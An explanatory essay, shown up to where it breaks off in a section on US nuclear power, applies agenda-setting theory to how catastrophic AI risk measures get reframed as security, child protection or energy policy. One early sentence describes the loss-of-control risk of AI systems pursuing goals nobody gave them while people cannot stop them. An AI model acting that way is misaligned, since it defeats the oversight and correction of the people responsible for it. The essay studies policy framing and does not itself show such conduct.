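# Agenda-setting theory and AI risk policy: why a reframed problem attracts unintended solutions

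## What agenda-setting theory studies and how it came to AI risk

Agenda-setting theory, a branch of political science, studies how some subjects get a government's attention while others wait, and how people's understanding of a subject affects the remedy they attach to it. The American Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is a well-known example of a remedy that followed from a change of subject.

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, wrote his novel *The Jungle* to expose the conditions of immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, but readers focused on the meat. Amid the uproar, Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana worked with the Department of Agriculture and introduced the bill that became the Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair*. "I aimed at the public's heart," Sinclair wrote that October, "and by accident I hit it in the stomach." He later recalled complaining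 to President Theodore Roosevelt that meat inspection was getting all the attention and labour inspection none, and Roosevelt replying that he had the power to remedy the first evil but not the second.

The quip simplifies the history. Sinclair did urge Roosevelt to put federal inspectors in the packing houses, but he most wanted relief for the workers. The historian Dominic Pacyga, in pages that the Chicago broadcaster WTTW has put online, judges that the novel failed in that aim, and adds that Roosevelt had long wanted more regulation of the industry. Federal inspection also began before 1906. According to *FSIS History*, the US Department of Agriculture's timeline of its inspection service, the department had had a Bureau of Animal Industry since 1884, and laws of 1890 and 1891 required inspection of meat and cattle for export, after American producers and packers had asked for a programme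 that would help them sell abroad. The new Act enlarged the inspection force, which USDA puts at 981 in 1906 and 2,290 a year later. The department therefore already employed meat inspectors when dirty meat disgusted the public. If Roosevelt's answer was right, there was nothing comparable for the workers.

### The basic concepts

Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, describe a field that follows issues through government over long periods to explain why attention to them rises or falls and what effects this has. They report that later empirical work found serious policy change more likely when a government pays more attention to an issue, refuting an older school's view that politicians give a lot of attention to issues they intend to do nothing about. They also observe that attention to an issue seldom rises or falls without a change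 in how people understand it, so researchers who study attention have also had to study how issues are defined.

Agenda-setting theory goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that the outcome of a dispute depends on how many people it draws in, which depends in turn on how the parties define the issue. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added in 1962 that people also exercise power by controlling which alternatives are considered at all. Most of the field's present vocabulary comes from two later books, John Kingdon's in 1984 on how problems become attached to ready-made proposals, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's in 1993 on why long periods of stability give way to sudden change. Most of the early evidence is American, and scholars still argue over how well it applies to parliamentary systems, which offer fewer places to take an issue. In media studies, "agenda-setting"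 instead means the power of the press to tell people what to think about, and in voting theory it means a chair's power to set the order of votes.

A condition is something people put up with, and it becomes a problem when they think somebody ought to fix it. People put up with winter, for example, but they expect somebody to plough the roads. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) take the usual requirements for a problem from a textbook: the public finds the matter intolerable, government can do something about it, and people generally accept that government should.

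Suppose that drivers speed through the crossing outside a primary school. A town council's agenda is the set of subjects it is seriously considering at a given time, and after a near miss the crossing may go to the top. The council could then hire a crossing guard, lay speed bumps, install a camera or build a fence, and each of these alternatives has its own supporters. Parents who want speed bumps may convince everyone that the crossing matters, but the council may still choose a fence.

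The choice depends partly on the issue definition, or frame, which is an account of what the problem is, who causes it and why it matters. If reckless drivers cause the danger, fines look sensible. If the road's design encourages speeding, the road needs rebuilding, and if children run out without looking, the school should teach them to look. Perry and Uuk give the real example of access to transport for disabled people. When officials treat it as a transport problem, buying special vans is an acceptable answer. When they treat it as a matter of civil rights, buses and subways need a costly refit so that everyone can use them. More facts would not settle which definition is right. Perry and Uuk borrow an example from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, who points out that research can establish how AIDS spreads but not whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue.

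A policy image is how people generally understand an issue at a given time, a mixture of fact and emotional tone. Campaigners against autonomous weapons first warned of "armed quadcopters" and got little press. Coverage became substantial after they renamed the same devices "slaughterbots" and released a short film.

A venue is an institution with authority to decide. The council, the police and the school board can each decide something about the crossing, and a parent who looks for the most sympathetic of them is venue shopping. A policy subsystem is the officials, groups and experts who regularly handle one field, along with the problems and tools they accept. Road engineers, for instance, have design manuals, suppliers and settled opinions about speed bumps. A policy instrument, or tool, is the means a policy uses, such as a licence, a reporting duty, an export ban, a subsidy or liability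 for damage.

Venue and subsystem can vary separately. A single venue, such as a state legislature, may handle a bill on AI as insurance business or as criminal justice, and each involves different experts and party loyalties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately attaching a new issue to whichever existing field is most politically favorable.

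### Catastrophic AI risk and its other labels

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass harm, through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse would include building a biological weapon with a model's help. Loss of control would mean AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. Proposed remedies include mandatory safety tests, licences for the largest models and limits on the supply of computing hardware.

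People who want such measures have reasons to argue for them on other grounds. The mass harm they fear lies mostly in the future, while a test or a delay costs a developer money now. Political scientists call a group with more than a passing interest in an issue a "public", and Perry and Uuk thought that few publics would form around AI risk because the problem is "remote, costly, or even abstract and uncertain". They added that many policymakers look no further than the next election. Their 2019 judgement is now partly out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 state lawmakers were examining what developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe, alongside rules on chatbots for children and on AI in hiring. But developers would still have to pay now to prevent harm that lies mostly in the future, and an official who prevents a disaster cannot point to victims to show that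 the measure was needed.

The issue also lacked a settled place in government. Aviation policy has a regulator and legislators who know that regulator. Jacobson and colleagues write that American AI policy between 2019 and 2022 had no policy subsystem of its own, no settled coalitions and no "obvious institutional home". They see this as an opportunity, because a bill's sponsors could place it in an area where the parties did not yet disagree. People worried about catastrophe can use the same openness to advance their proposals under established policy areas. They can present limits on chip exports as national security, rules for chatbots as child protection, restrictions on data centres as energy policy, and public funding for testing as support for the country's competitiveness.

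A relabelled measure is one that some supporters want because of catastrophic AI risk but that is promoted or enacted for another stated purpose. This does not imply deceit. A senator may care about both a rival's army and runaway AI, but mention only the army because that argument persuades more colleagues. Most supporters may want the measure only for its stated purpose. If no supporter has catastrophic risk in mind, however, the measure is an ordinary security or child-protection law, regardless of any good it does.

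Relabelling also differs from Perry and Uuk's distinction between direct and indirect policies, which concerns how a policy acts on the risk. They call a policy direct if it explicitly governs AI to reduce risk, as rules for developing advanced AI would, and indirect if it works through something else. Their example of an indirect policy is a strong general privacy law, which would slow developers down by leaving them with less training data. Whether a policy is relabelled depends on the reason its promoters give, so a duty on AI developers to report their tests could be relabelled if its sponsors defended it purely as counter-espionage.

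### How policy-process theory reached AI

In a 2019 essay, Brandon Perry, an independent researcher, and Risto Uuk, of the group Effective Altruism Estonia, complained that writers on AI risk had proposed remedies for years without anyone asking systematically how a legislature would treat them. These remedies included a moratorium on research into human-level AI, treaties, review boards and safety funding. Perry and Uuk argued that the process of turning a proposal into law often distorts it, weakens it or even makes it work against its purpose.

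They tried this out on an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had suggested building a limited AI to watch the world and prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence. They imagined sending the idea through a legislature and an executive branch as "Policy X", and asked whether the resulting programme would still watch for superintelligence or would expand into other kinds of surveillance. They wanted a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study such questions, and they went through the stages of policymaking from identifying a problem to evaluating a programme.

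They also borrowed Theodore Lowi's argument that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to machines would move wealth between classes and probably start a national fight, while AI safety standards would mostly involve regulators, experts and businesses. If Lowi is right, the two policies would meet different opponents even though both could reduce the same risk.

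Perry and Uuk offered the essay as a conversation starter, and it contains no data of its own. They conceded that scholars had heavily criticised the model of orderly stages it relies on, and they left out Baumgartner and Jones's theory of sudden change. The essay is valuable for the questions it raises, including whether there is any way to determine how framing will affect the content of a policy.

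Political scientists produced evidence in the 2020s, though most of it concerned AI policy in general. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government had curated between 2016 and 2020. The documents paid a lot of attention to ethics, but Schiff found that broad statements about it often failed to become specific policy solutions. The events and indicators cited as problems were mostly economic or geopolitical. This matters for relabelling because a concern can appear throughout a government's documents without leading to a policy instrument. Schiff suggests as possible reasons that ethics-related remedies were technically hard or clashed with policymakers' values, and that agencies in particular sectors faced institutional limits.

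Other researchers studied states and cities. Jacobson and colleagues cite work that found local officials of both parties in favour of using AI to plan for natural disasters, and other work that found state legislators divided by party over AI in consumer protection, although the technology was broadly the same in both policy fields. Jacobson and colleagues' own study combines a survey of legislators with case studies of enacted laws. It gave the literature its clearest account of how sponsors choose a policy field for an AI bill, though it did not focus mainly on catastrophic risk.

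### AI policy from 2022 to mid-2026

The main events, chiefly American:

- 2022: In October the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT. State legislatures had introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills since 2019, some with strong support from both parties.
- 2023: In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and both countries founded AI safety institutes.
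- 2024: Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May, the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August, and California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from large models in September.
- 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, and his administration later renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic risk. In November, as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts, Trump demanded a single federal standard in place of fifty state regimes, and in December he signed an executive order to that end.
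- 2026: The White House published its policy framework in March. It asks for a federal standard that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, after two attempts in Congress had failed, according to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act with the same general purpose. By July about 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI legislation, by the count of Tech Policy Press (2026).

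### The question

If people who want a measure because of catastrophic AI risk promote it as security, competitiveness, child protection or energy policy, the new description may change which institution decides and which policy instrument that institution prefers. The important question is whether the resulting law still lowers the risk that led them to want the measure.

When a problem is relabeled, a measure can pass unchanged but no longer serve its original purpose. Officials might enforce a ban on chip exports against a rival's armed forces, for example, and ignore a reckless laboratory at home. Relabeling may also lead to a different measure altogether. A bill that began as a safety test for large models could end as an age check for chatbots.

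Judging the result requires comparing it with what the original label would have achieved, which may be nothing. Roosevelt said he had no power over the working conditions of the packers' employees. If the public's sympathy had stayed with those employees, as Sinclair wished, Congress might not have passed any new law on the packing houses in 1906.

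## Why ready-made solutions attach to new problems

Federal meat inspection, the remedy in 1906, predated the public outcry it answered. The model of stages that Perry and Uuk relied on puts the problem first. Political scientists who doubt that order mostly build on an article about how universities make decisions.

### The garbage can model

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have vague or conflicting aims, do not really understand how the organisation's procedures produce results, and vary in how much time they give it. Universities are the main example, but the paper claims that almost any organisation works this way some of the time.

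On this account, a decision results from four more or less independent streams. Problems are whatever troubles people inside or outside the organisation. Solutions are things that somebody is already offering. A payroll office may look for a computer, but people with computers to offer also look for offices that could use one. Participants come and go depending on what else demands their time. Choice opportunities are occasions when the organisation must decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend money. Each choice opportunity is a "garbage can" into which people throw the problems and solutions they have at the time.

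Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer program to work out what would follow. It treats attention as a quantity of energy and runs for 20 periods, with ten participants, ten choices and 20 problems. In each period the program takes these steps:

1. It opens any new choice and brings in any new problems. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods.
2. It attaches every unsolved problem to one open choice, namely whichever looked closest to a decision at the end of the period before.
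3. It sends every participant to one open choice by the same rule.
4. It adds up the energy that participants have spent on each choice so far, after multiplying it by 0.6. This "solution coefficient" represents how good the available solutions are.
5. It adds up the energy that each choice requires, which depends on the problems attached to it at that moment. If the energy spent is at least the energy required, the organisation makes the choice and solves those problems.

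A choice with no problems attached requires no energy, so the organisation can make it at once. Decisions can therefore come about in three ways. In a decision by resolution, participants work on the attached problems until they have solved them. In a decision by oversight, the organisation makes a new choice before any problem has reached it. In a decision by flight, problems hold up a choice until a more attractive one opens and they move to it. The organisation can then make the first choice without solving them.

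An invented example shows all three. A town council has three problems: speeding outside the school, a missing pavement and late school buses. Each requires 2.2 units of energy, for a total of 6.6. Four councillors each supply 0.5 units per period, for a total of 2.0, which the coefficient reduces to 1.2.

| Period | New choice | Problems attached to | Councillors working on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
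| 1 | Road contract | Road contract | Road contract | 1.2 of 6.6 units, no decision |
| 2 | Budget | Budget | Budget | Council signs the road contract (flight); budget has 1.2 of 6.6 |
| 3 to 5 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget rises to 4.8 of 6.6 |
| 6 | Hiring a clerk | Budget | Hiring | Council hires the clerk (oversight) |
| 7 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget rises to 6.0 of 6.6 |
| 8 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget reaches 7.2, and the council passes it and solves all three problems (resolution) |

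In period 2 the road contract is still 5.4 units short, while a problem that moves to the empty budget needs only its own 2.2 units, so all three problems move there. By period 6 the budget is only 1.8 units short, and the problems stay where they are. The council has made three decisions by the end, but the road contract did not address speeding, even though it looked like the obvious place to do so.

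Cohen and colleagues' simulation varied four features of the organisation. The first was the energy each problem required, which was 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units. The total effective supply over a run was 66 units, so even the heaviest load was solvable in principle. The other three features were which problems could reach which choices, which participants could take part in which choices, and how energy was divided between senior and junior people. Each feature had three settings, which made 81 kinds of organisation. They ran each kind with four orders of arrival, for 324 runs in all.

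The average organisation made nine of its ten choices and left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices it made resolved anything, and even that slightly overstates the share, because it includes choices where some problems fled and the organisation solved the rest. The share depended heavily on the rules of access. When any problem could reach any choice, 26% of choices were resolutions, compared with 58% when each problem could reach only one. Where the organisation ranked its choices, it made 86% of important early choices by flight or oversight, but only 54% of unimportant early ones. Organisations solved 25% of low-ranked problems that arrived late, compared with 44% to 48% of problems in the other groups.

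Decision by flight is the most useful of these ideas for thinking about relabelled measures. A bill can become easy to pass because it no longer addresses the hardest problem. If a sponsor removes the provisions on catastrophic risk from an AI bill and the rest passes, the legislature has made a decision without resolving the problem that first led some supporters to back the bill.

### Objections to the simulation

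The program leaves out separate solutions, the part of the theory that policy scholars later cared about most. It has only the coefficient of 0.6. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that this is the same as having a single solution that everybody uses for everything. Cohen and colleagues got consistent results when they varied the coefficient from period to period, but that only replaces one universal solution with another. The simulation therefore could not have shown that people with solutions go looking for problems. That claim rests on the observations of universities that the model started from.

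Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original simulation and found that its agents move together, much as the councillors and problems do in the example above, which is strange for a model of anarchy. They judged the simulation incompatible with the verbal theory, found that later work had made many of the original faults worse, and called for a fundamental overhaul.

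Fioretti and Lomi agreed that the original program matched the verbal theory only loosely, and attributed this to the technology of the early 1970s. They wrote a new version in which participants, choices, problems and solutions are all separate and meet at random. They report that a few of the 1972 conclusions were artefacts of the old code, but that the basic ones held over a wide range of settings. Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts (2012), later presented three garbage can models of their own in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*. These models can look chaotic in the short run but still give testable predictions based on how much people disagree, what they attend to and how often they make mistakes. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, treat problems, people and solutions as queues, partly to answer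 the criticism that the garbage can is a metaphor rather than a model.

So the idea has survived, though the exact percentages from 1972 deserve little weight. Only evidence from legislatures can show whether a legislature behaves like any of these programs.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon's 1984 book brought the garbage can model into the study of government. He interviewed more than 240 people involved in American federal policy, mostly on health and transport. Mucciaroni writes in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that Kingdon treated settled institutions and procedures as the can and focused on its contents, which he sorted into three streams: problems, solutions and politics. Different people control each stream, and each stream has its own timetable.

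In the problem stream, conditions become problems. An indicator such as unemployment may worsen, a disaster may draw attention, or people may complain about an existing programme. The facts are not enough by themselves, because officials also need a standard to judge them by. One generation may accept an unemployment rate that the next finds intolerable, and Mucciaroni observes that only history explains where people set that standard.

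Solutions develop elsewhere, among specialists such as academics, civil servants, congressional staff and interest-group analysts. They circulate papers and criticise one another's proposals for years. Kingdon compared the process to life emerging from a primeval soup. Ideas bump into each other and combine, and most disappear. Those that last tend to be technically feasible, fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost. Specialists also try to guess what the public and elected politicians will accept.

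At the school crossing, an engineer would rule out a device that stops every speeding car, because nobody has one that works. People would think it unreasonable for a council to close the road to all traffic, and a tunnel would cost too much. Speed bumps would be workable, acceptable and affordable, so the design would be ready before the near miss that puts the crossing on the agenda. But specialists often apply these three tests before they know which problem will bring a proposal to a government's attention, and a proposal can pass them all and still suit that problem badly.

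The political stream consists of the national mood, the strength of organised interests, and changes of personnel in Congress and the administration. Elections drive much of it, and they happen whether or not anyone has a good proposal ready.

When the three streams line up, a policy window opens, a short period when a proposal has an unusually good chance. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law expires and Congress has to renew it, and others open after a disaster or a surprising election. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has invested time, money or reputation in a proposal, then tries to couple the streams by presenting the proposal as the answer to the current problem. The window may close soon, so an entrepreneur who only then starts drafting will probably be too late. This time limit explains the success of ready-made solutions more plainly than the image of solutions chasing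 problems does.

One of the best examples still comes from Kingdon's transport interviews. Advocates of federal money for urban mass transit first presented transit as a way to reduce traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce pollution when air pollution became prominent, and then as a way to save fuel when energy became prominent. The buses and trains were much the same each time. The advocates didn't have to be dishonest, because mass transit plausibly helps with all three problems.

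Nikolaos Zahariadis later used the framework to explain why Britain and France sold state-owned companies. In Mucciaroni's account of his argument, policymakers considered the sales feasible and compatible with their values, government budgets were strained and the public resisted new taxes, and parties with no attachment to public enterprise came to power. In some cases, specialists had developed the idea of privatisation before the problem it was eventually used to address had appeared.

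Kingdon also described spillover, in which success on one subject makes success on a related one more likely. The first law sets a precedent, and its supporters keep their coalition together and look for the next target. He illustrated this with Congress's deregulation of airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Trucking deregulation also had other causes. Mucciaroni cites work showing that a steep rise in fuel prices in the mid-1970s had led farmers and manufacturers who shipped goods by truck to ally with liberal consumer groups. The possibility of spillover gives people a reason to support a narrow law that does little for their main concern. They may hope that a duty to report one kind of AI incident will make it easier to require reports of others, but nothing guarantees that anybody will take the next step.

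### Disputes over the streams

The most common criticism of Kingdon's framework is that it makes policy look too random. Mucciaroni doubts that the streams are as separate as Kingdon supposed. Experts adjust their proposals to what politicians want, including re-election, and choose provisions and evidence to win support. Problems also affect politics, as when a worsening economy changes who holds office. And a problem and its solution can be linked from the beginning. Treasury officials who wanted to close loopholes in the American income tax first argued that the loopholes were unfair. Others later supported the same reform because the tax code was too complicated or distorted the economy, but fairness remained one of the main arguments.

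Michael McLendon's study of higher education, as Mucciaroni reports it, supports Kingdon. McLendon used 61 interviews and other material to study how three American states came to consider giving their public colleges more independence in the 1980s and 1990s. The garbage can account fitted much better than two rival accounts, one in which policy changes by small steps and one in which officials weigh all the options. Supporters had developed decentralisation before the problem it came to address, and the streams showed "a surprising degree of independence".

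Scott Robinson and Warren Eller reached the opposite result. They surveyed school superintendents in Texas about who took part in local policy on preventing violence. People who helped define the problem were far more likely to help choose the solution, whereas they should have been less likely to if the streams were separate. Experts also did not crowd out teachers and parents. Mucciaroni suggests that local government may differ from the federal government, which Kingdon studied.

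The two studies also measured different things. Robinson and Eller looked at whether the same people work on problems and solutions, while McLendon's most relevant finding is about whether the problem or the solution came first. A small group could work on both and still propose a solution it had drafted ten years earlier. Timing matters more for relabelled measures, and Kingdon's account of it holds up reasonably well, though the evidence covers only three states and one subject.

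It is also hard to imagine evidence that would refute the framework as a whole. Mucciaroni asks whether an item could ever reach the agenda if nobody in power regarded it as a problem, or if the political environment was against it. The framework's own definitions rule this out, so a researcher will find a problem, a solution and a favourable moment behind any successful law. Mucciaroni proposes sorting problems, solutions and political conditions into types, and then predicting which combinations succeed. Robinson and Eller's survey shows that at least one part of the theory can fail a test. But although Google Scholar listed 6,650 citations of Kingdon's book in June 2011, Mucciaroni found surprisingly few studies of public policy that used the model or tested hypotheses drawn from it.

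A more serious weakness of Kingdon's framework, for anyone interested in relabelling, is that it explains when policy changes better than it explains which policy wins. Mucciaroni blames this partly on its neglect of slow-moving forces such as culture, institutions and earlier laws. During the Depression of the 1930s, for instance, some governments considered Keynesian economics a plausible answer and others did not, partly because only some had institutions that gave Keynesian economists access to decision-makers. Similarly, an observer cannot predict from an open window alone whether Congress will choose a safety test or an export ban, because the choice depends in part on who has kept each proposal ready.

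### Who keeps solutions ready

Kingdon wrote about entrepreneurs and communities of specialists, but he was vague about who does what. In *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making*, Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee (2017) assign a different group to each stream. Epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts, define problems. Advocacy coalitions fight the political battles. Instrument constituencies, which are networks of people united by promoting one policy instrument, supply the solutions. The same person can belong to more than one group.

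Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons introduced the term "instrument constituency" in a study of emissions trading in Europe. *How Solutions Chase Problems*, by Béland and Howlett, quotes their definition, which covers people in universities, consultancies, government, business and civil society. These people are united by their part in maintaining the "stories, knowledge, practice and tools" that an instrument needs to survive. An emissions market needs economists who can explain it, officials who can run it and firms that earn fees from the trades. All of them have reasons to want another such market, regardless of the pollutant.

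Béland and Howlett looked for the same pattern in social policy. Their first case is social insurance, in which workers or employers pay contributions that entitle the workers to benefits. After Bismarck's government introduced it in Germany in the late nineteenth century, reformers in other countries studied the German schemes and campaigned for their own. The American Association for Labor Legislation recommended social insurance for risks as different as illness and unemployment. The International Labour Organization began promoting social insurance between the world wars and still does.

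President Franklin Roosevelt preferred contributory old-age insurance because he thought workers who had paid into it would regard their pensions as an earned right, which would make it harder for later conservative governments to take them away. Congress adopted it in 1935. Federal officials then worked with academics and trade unions to expand the system. The officials and their allies controlled appointments to the advisory councils that planned its future, so the councils kept recommending expansion. By the early 1970s the United States had added hospital insurance for older people and automatic benefit increases.

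The second case is pension privatisation, which replaces a guaranteed public pension with a personal savings account whose value depends partly on investment returns. Economists were debating it in the 1970s, and Chile's military government adopted it in the early 1980s. José Piñera, the minister responsible, later promoted it in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. The World Bank endorsed it in 1994, and adoptions rose quickly, mainly in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

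The promoters linked their pension accounts to worries about the cost of an ageing population, although the idea was older than that debate. Parts of the financial industry liked the accounts because the contributions would provide money for investment, which has little to do with repairing public pension schemes. A policy instrument can thus attract supporters who want it for different purposes, as a relabelled measure does.

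The constituencies behind a solution can also lose, as supporters of pension privatization did in the 2000s. New experts joined the World Bank's leadership around 2000, and the Bank became more critical of the policy. President George W. Bush tried to introduce personal accounts in Social Security in 2005 and failed, against opposition that included AARP, the large lobby for older Americans. Adoptions of pension privatization had already slowed before the 2008 financial crisis made matters worse. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was still making the case for it in 2014, when the subject was nowhere near the federal agenda. Such persistence keeps a proposal available for a later policy window.

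Béland and Howlett meant these cases to show that instrument constituencies exist outside environmental policy, and did not attempt a strict causal argument. The cases are fairly convincing for that purpose, but less convincing as evidence that such groups care only about the instrument. The American officials wanted to reduce poverty in old age as well as defend social insurance, and Béland and Howlett at one point call the same network an epistemic community, which in their scheme is the group that works on problems. People can be attached to both an instrument and a cause, so it is safer to treat devotion to an instrument as a matter of degree.

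Advocates outside a permanent network can behave similarly. Jessica Boscarino used the phrase "problem surfing" in her study of how advocacy groups argued over American forestry between 1971 and 1994. An advocate keeps the same proposal but changes the problem it is meant to solve as public attention moves. For example, a group could defend limits on logging on public land as protection for wildlife while an endangered species is in the news, and as protection for drinking water a few years later.

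Promoting a relabelled AI measure is a kind of problem surfing, since its supporters keep the measure but change the stated reason for it. However, they cannot stop others from attaching different solutions to the problem they have chosen. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank, for example, clashed over pensions, each promoting its own instrument for the same ageing populations. A safety test for AI models that is promoted as child protection could similarly end up as an age check, if other child protection advocates have already drafted one and legislators find it easier to understand.

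## How a new definition moves an issue to other institutions

People who redefine an issue usually hope to win more support for their proposal. But a new definition also changes who takes part in the decision, and the newcomers often have proposals of their own.

### The cost of widening a conflict

Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight in which the bystanders decide the result. The losing side therefore has reason to involve more people, which the winning side has reason to prevent. Suppose the parents at the school crossing lose an argument with the council's road engineers. They could present the crossing as part of the town centre's traffic problem, and shopkeepers and cyclists might then come to the next meeting. Neither the parents nor the engineers would then control the outcome. The shopkeepers may want more parking and the cyclists a cycle lane, and a council that tries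 to please both may have no money left for speed bumps.

The terms of the argument also change when an issue reaches a wider audience. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) summarises work by Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, who pictured an issue's possible audiences as circles of increasing size. The smallest contains people who already sympathise, and the largest contains a general public that takes little interest in politics. Technical detail puts most of that public off, so an issue reaches them only through broad goals and striking symbols, which may have little to do with the original dispute. This is a problem for anyone promoting a technical measure such as a safety test for AI models, because whether the test reduces any risk depends on details that a wide audience is unlikely to follow.

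Widening a conflict can also turn a small loss into a larger one. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) cites Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in France, Germany and the Netherlands. She found that taking the debate to the voters did not necessarily help the disadvantaged side, contrary to Schattschneider's suggestion. When groups defending immigrants' rights won cases in national courts, their opponents went to the European Union and weakened the effect of those victories.

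### Blame and jurisdiction

Which outsiders join a conflict depends partly on whom people blame for the problem. Deborah Stone called an account of what produced a harm a "causal story", and pointed out that it also identifies who should stop the harm or pay for it. She sorted these stories by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether that person intended the result. A flood is an accident, arson is an intentional cause, and a car maker that sells a dangerous design without meaning to hurt anyone is an inadvertent cause. In her fourth category, mechanical causes, a machine or a person following orders carries out a harm that somebody else intended. Advocates usually try to move a harm out of the accident category, because nobody can be held responsible for an accident.

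New research moved the blame for injuries at work from the worker to the employer, and the blame for road deaths from careless drivers to car manufacturers. According to Cairney, public policy moved in the same direction in both cases. A change in how people measure a problem can have a similar effect. Americans who complained of racial discrimination once had to prove it was intentional. Policy changed a good deal when they could instead use statistics to show that chance could not explain the results of a selection process.

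People usually tell several competing causal stories about a problem. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, people could blame the terrorist, the developer that released the model without testing it, or the company that supplied the genetic material. The police, a technology regulator and a health department would each have some grounds to act, but with different tools.

An institution also needs formal authority. David King, who studied how committees of the US Congress acquire it, distinguished statutory jurisdiction, which comes from the list of subjects in the written rules, from common-law jurisdiction, which comes from precedent. A nonpartisan official, the parliamentarian, sends each new bill to a committee, and later bills on the same subject tend to follow the earlier ones. The written list seldom covers a new subject clearly, so the first few referrals strongly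 influence which committee gets it. Members who want the subject for their own committee can hold hearings on it, which do not require a bill, and can draft bills that amend laws the committee already oversees. King found that major revisions of the written rules mostly confirmed what precedent had already settled.

The way a bill is drafted can therefore determine who amends it. A bill might, for example, require AI developers to report their safety tests. In the House of Representatives, it would probably go to the Foreign Affairs Committee if its sponsor wrote it as an amendment to export-control law. It would probably go to Energy and Commerce if the Federal Trade Commission were to enforce it as consumer protection, and to the Science Committee if the National Institute of Standards and Technology were to collect the reports. The reporting requirement might start out the same in all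 three versions, but different members and staff would amend it.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones combined image and venue in punctuated equilibrium theory, which tries to explain why most policies hardly change for decades while a few change abruptly. They borrowed the name from a contested theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Their evidence came from eight American issues over the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book).

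In this theory, long periods of stability depend on a policy monopoly, a policy subsystem that a single interest dominates. A monopoly needs institutions with clear responsibility for the subject and a simple policy image that connects the subject to a value most people share. American pesticide policy had both for much of the twentieth century. The Department of Agriculture, the agriculture committees in Congress and the chemical industry ran it, and most people thought of pesticides as a scientific advance that would increase exports and reduce hunger. Consumers and environmentalists had little influence. Potential critics often stay away from a monopoly because the subject looks technical or because they think experts have already solved the problem.

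A monopoly produces negative feedback, meaning that a disturbance sets off a response that cancels it. If residents complained about aerial spraying, for example, the department's experts could adjust the dose and continue the programme.

Positive feedback means that one change makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate it with American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the number of congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime the country's most important problem rose together, at a time of riots in many cities. Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to know which of the three drove the others. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures later diverged, and specialists took over crime policy again.

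The interaction of image and venue determines whether a disturbance dies out or grows. A new image gives officials in another institution a reason to think the subject is their business. When those officials hold a hearing or decide a case, they give the new image publicity and authority, which can bring in a third institution. While Congress regarded tobacco as a crop, its agriculture committees oversaw and supported the industry. The Surgeon General's 1964 report established smoking as a cause of disease, and by the mid-1970s health committees were holding more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees. Baumgartner and Jones recount that most of the action that led to the national tobacco settlement later came from new legal theories that the attorney general of Mississippi promoted and others copied.

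Tobacco also shows how an issue's image favours some policy instruments over others. Governments that saw tobacco as an economic matter helped the industry, and governments that saw it as a health matter restricted sales and advertising. But attention doesn't guarantee either outcome, because reformers who get an issue onto the agenda often lose when the decision is made.

Attention can create or destroy a policy monopoly. In what Baumgartner and Jones call a wave of enthusiasm, people expect a new technology to solve a problem, and politicians set up institutions to promote it and leave the details to experts. In a wave of criticism, opponents recruit outsiders to attack those institutions. Nuclear power in the United States went through both waves.

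### Civilian nuclear power in the United States

After the first atomic bombs, Congress had to decide who would oversee a new subject. It created the Atomic Energy Commission to run the programme and, in 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise it. The Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over all bills on civilian and military nuclear power, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The Commission was supposed to regulate nuclear power as well as promote it, but it gave most of its attention and money to weapons and to promoting commercial reactors, according to a history published online by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded it as regulator.

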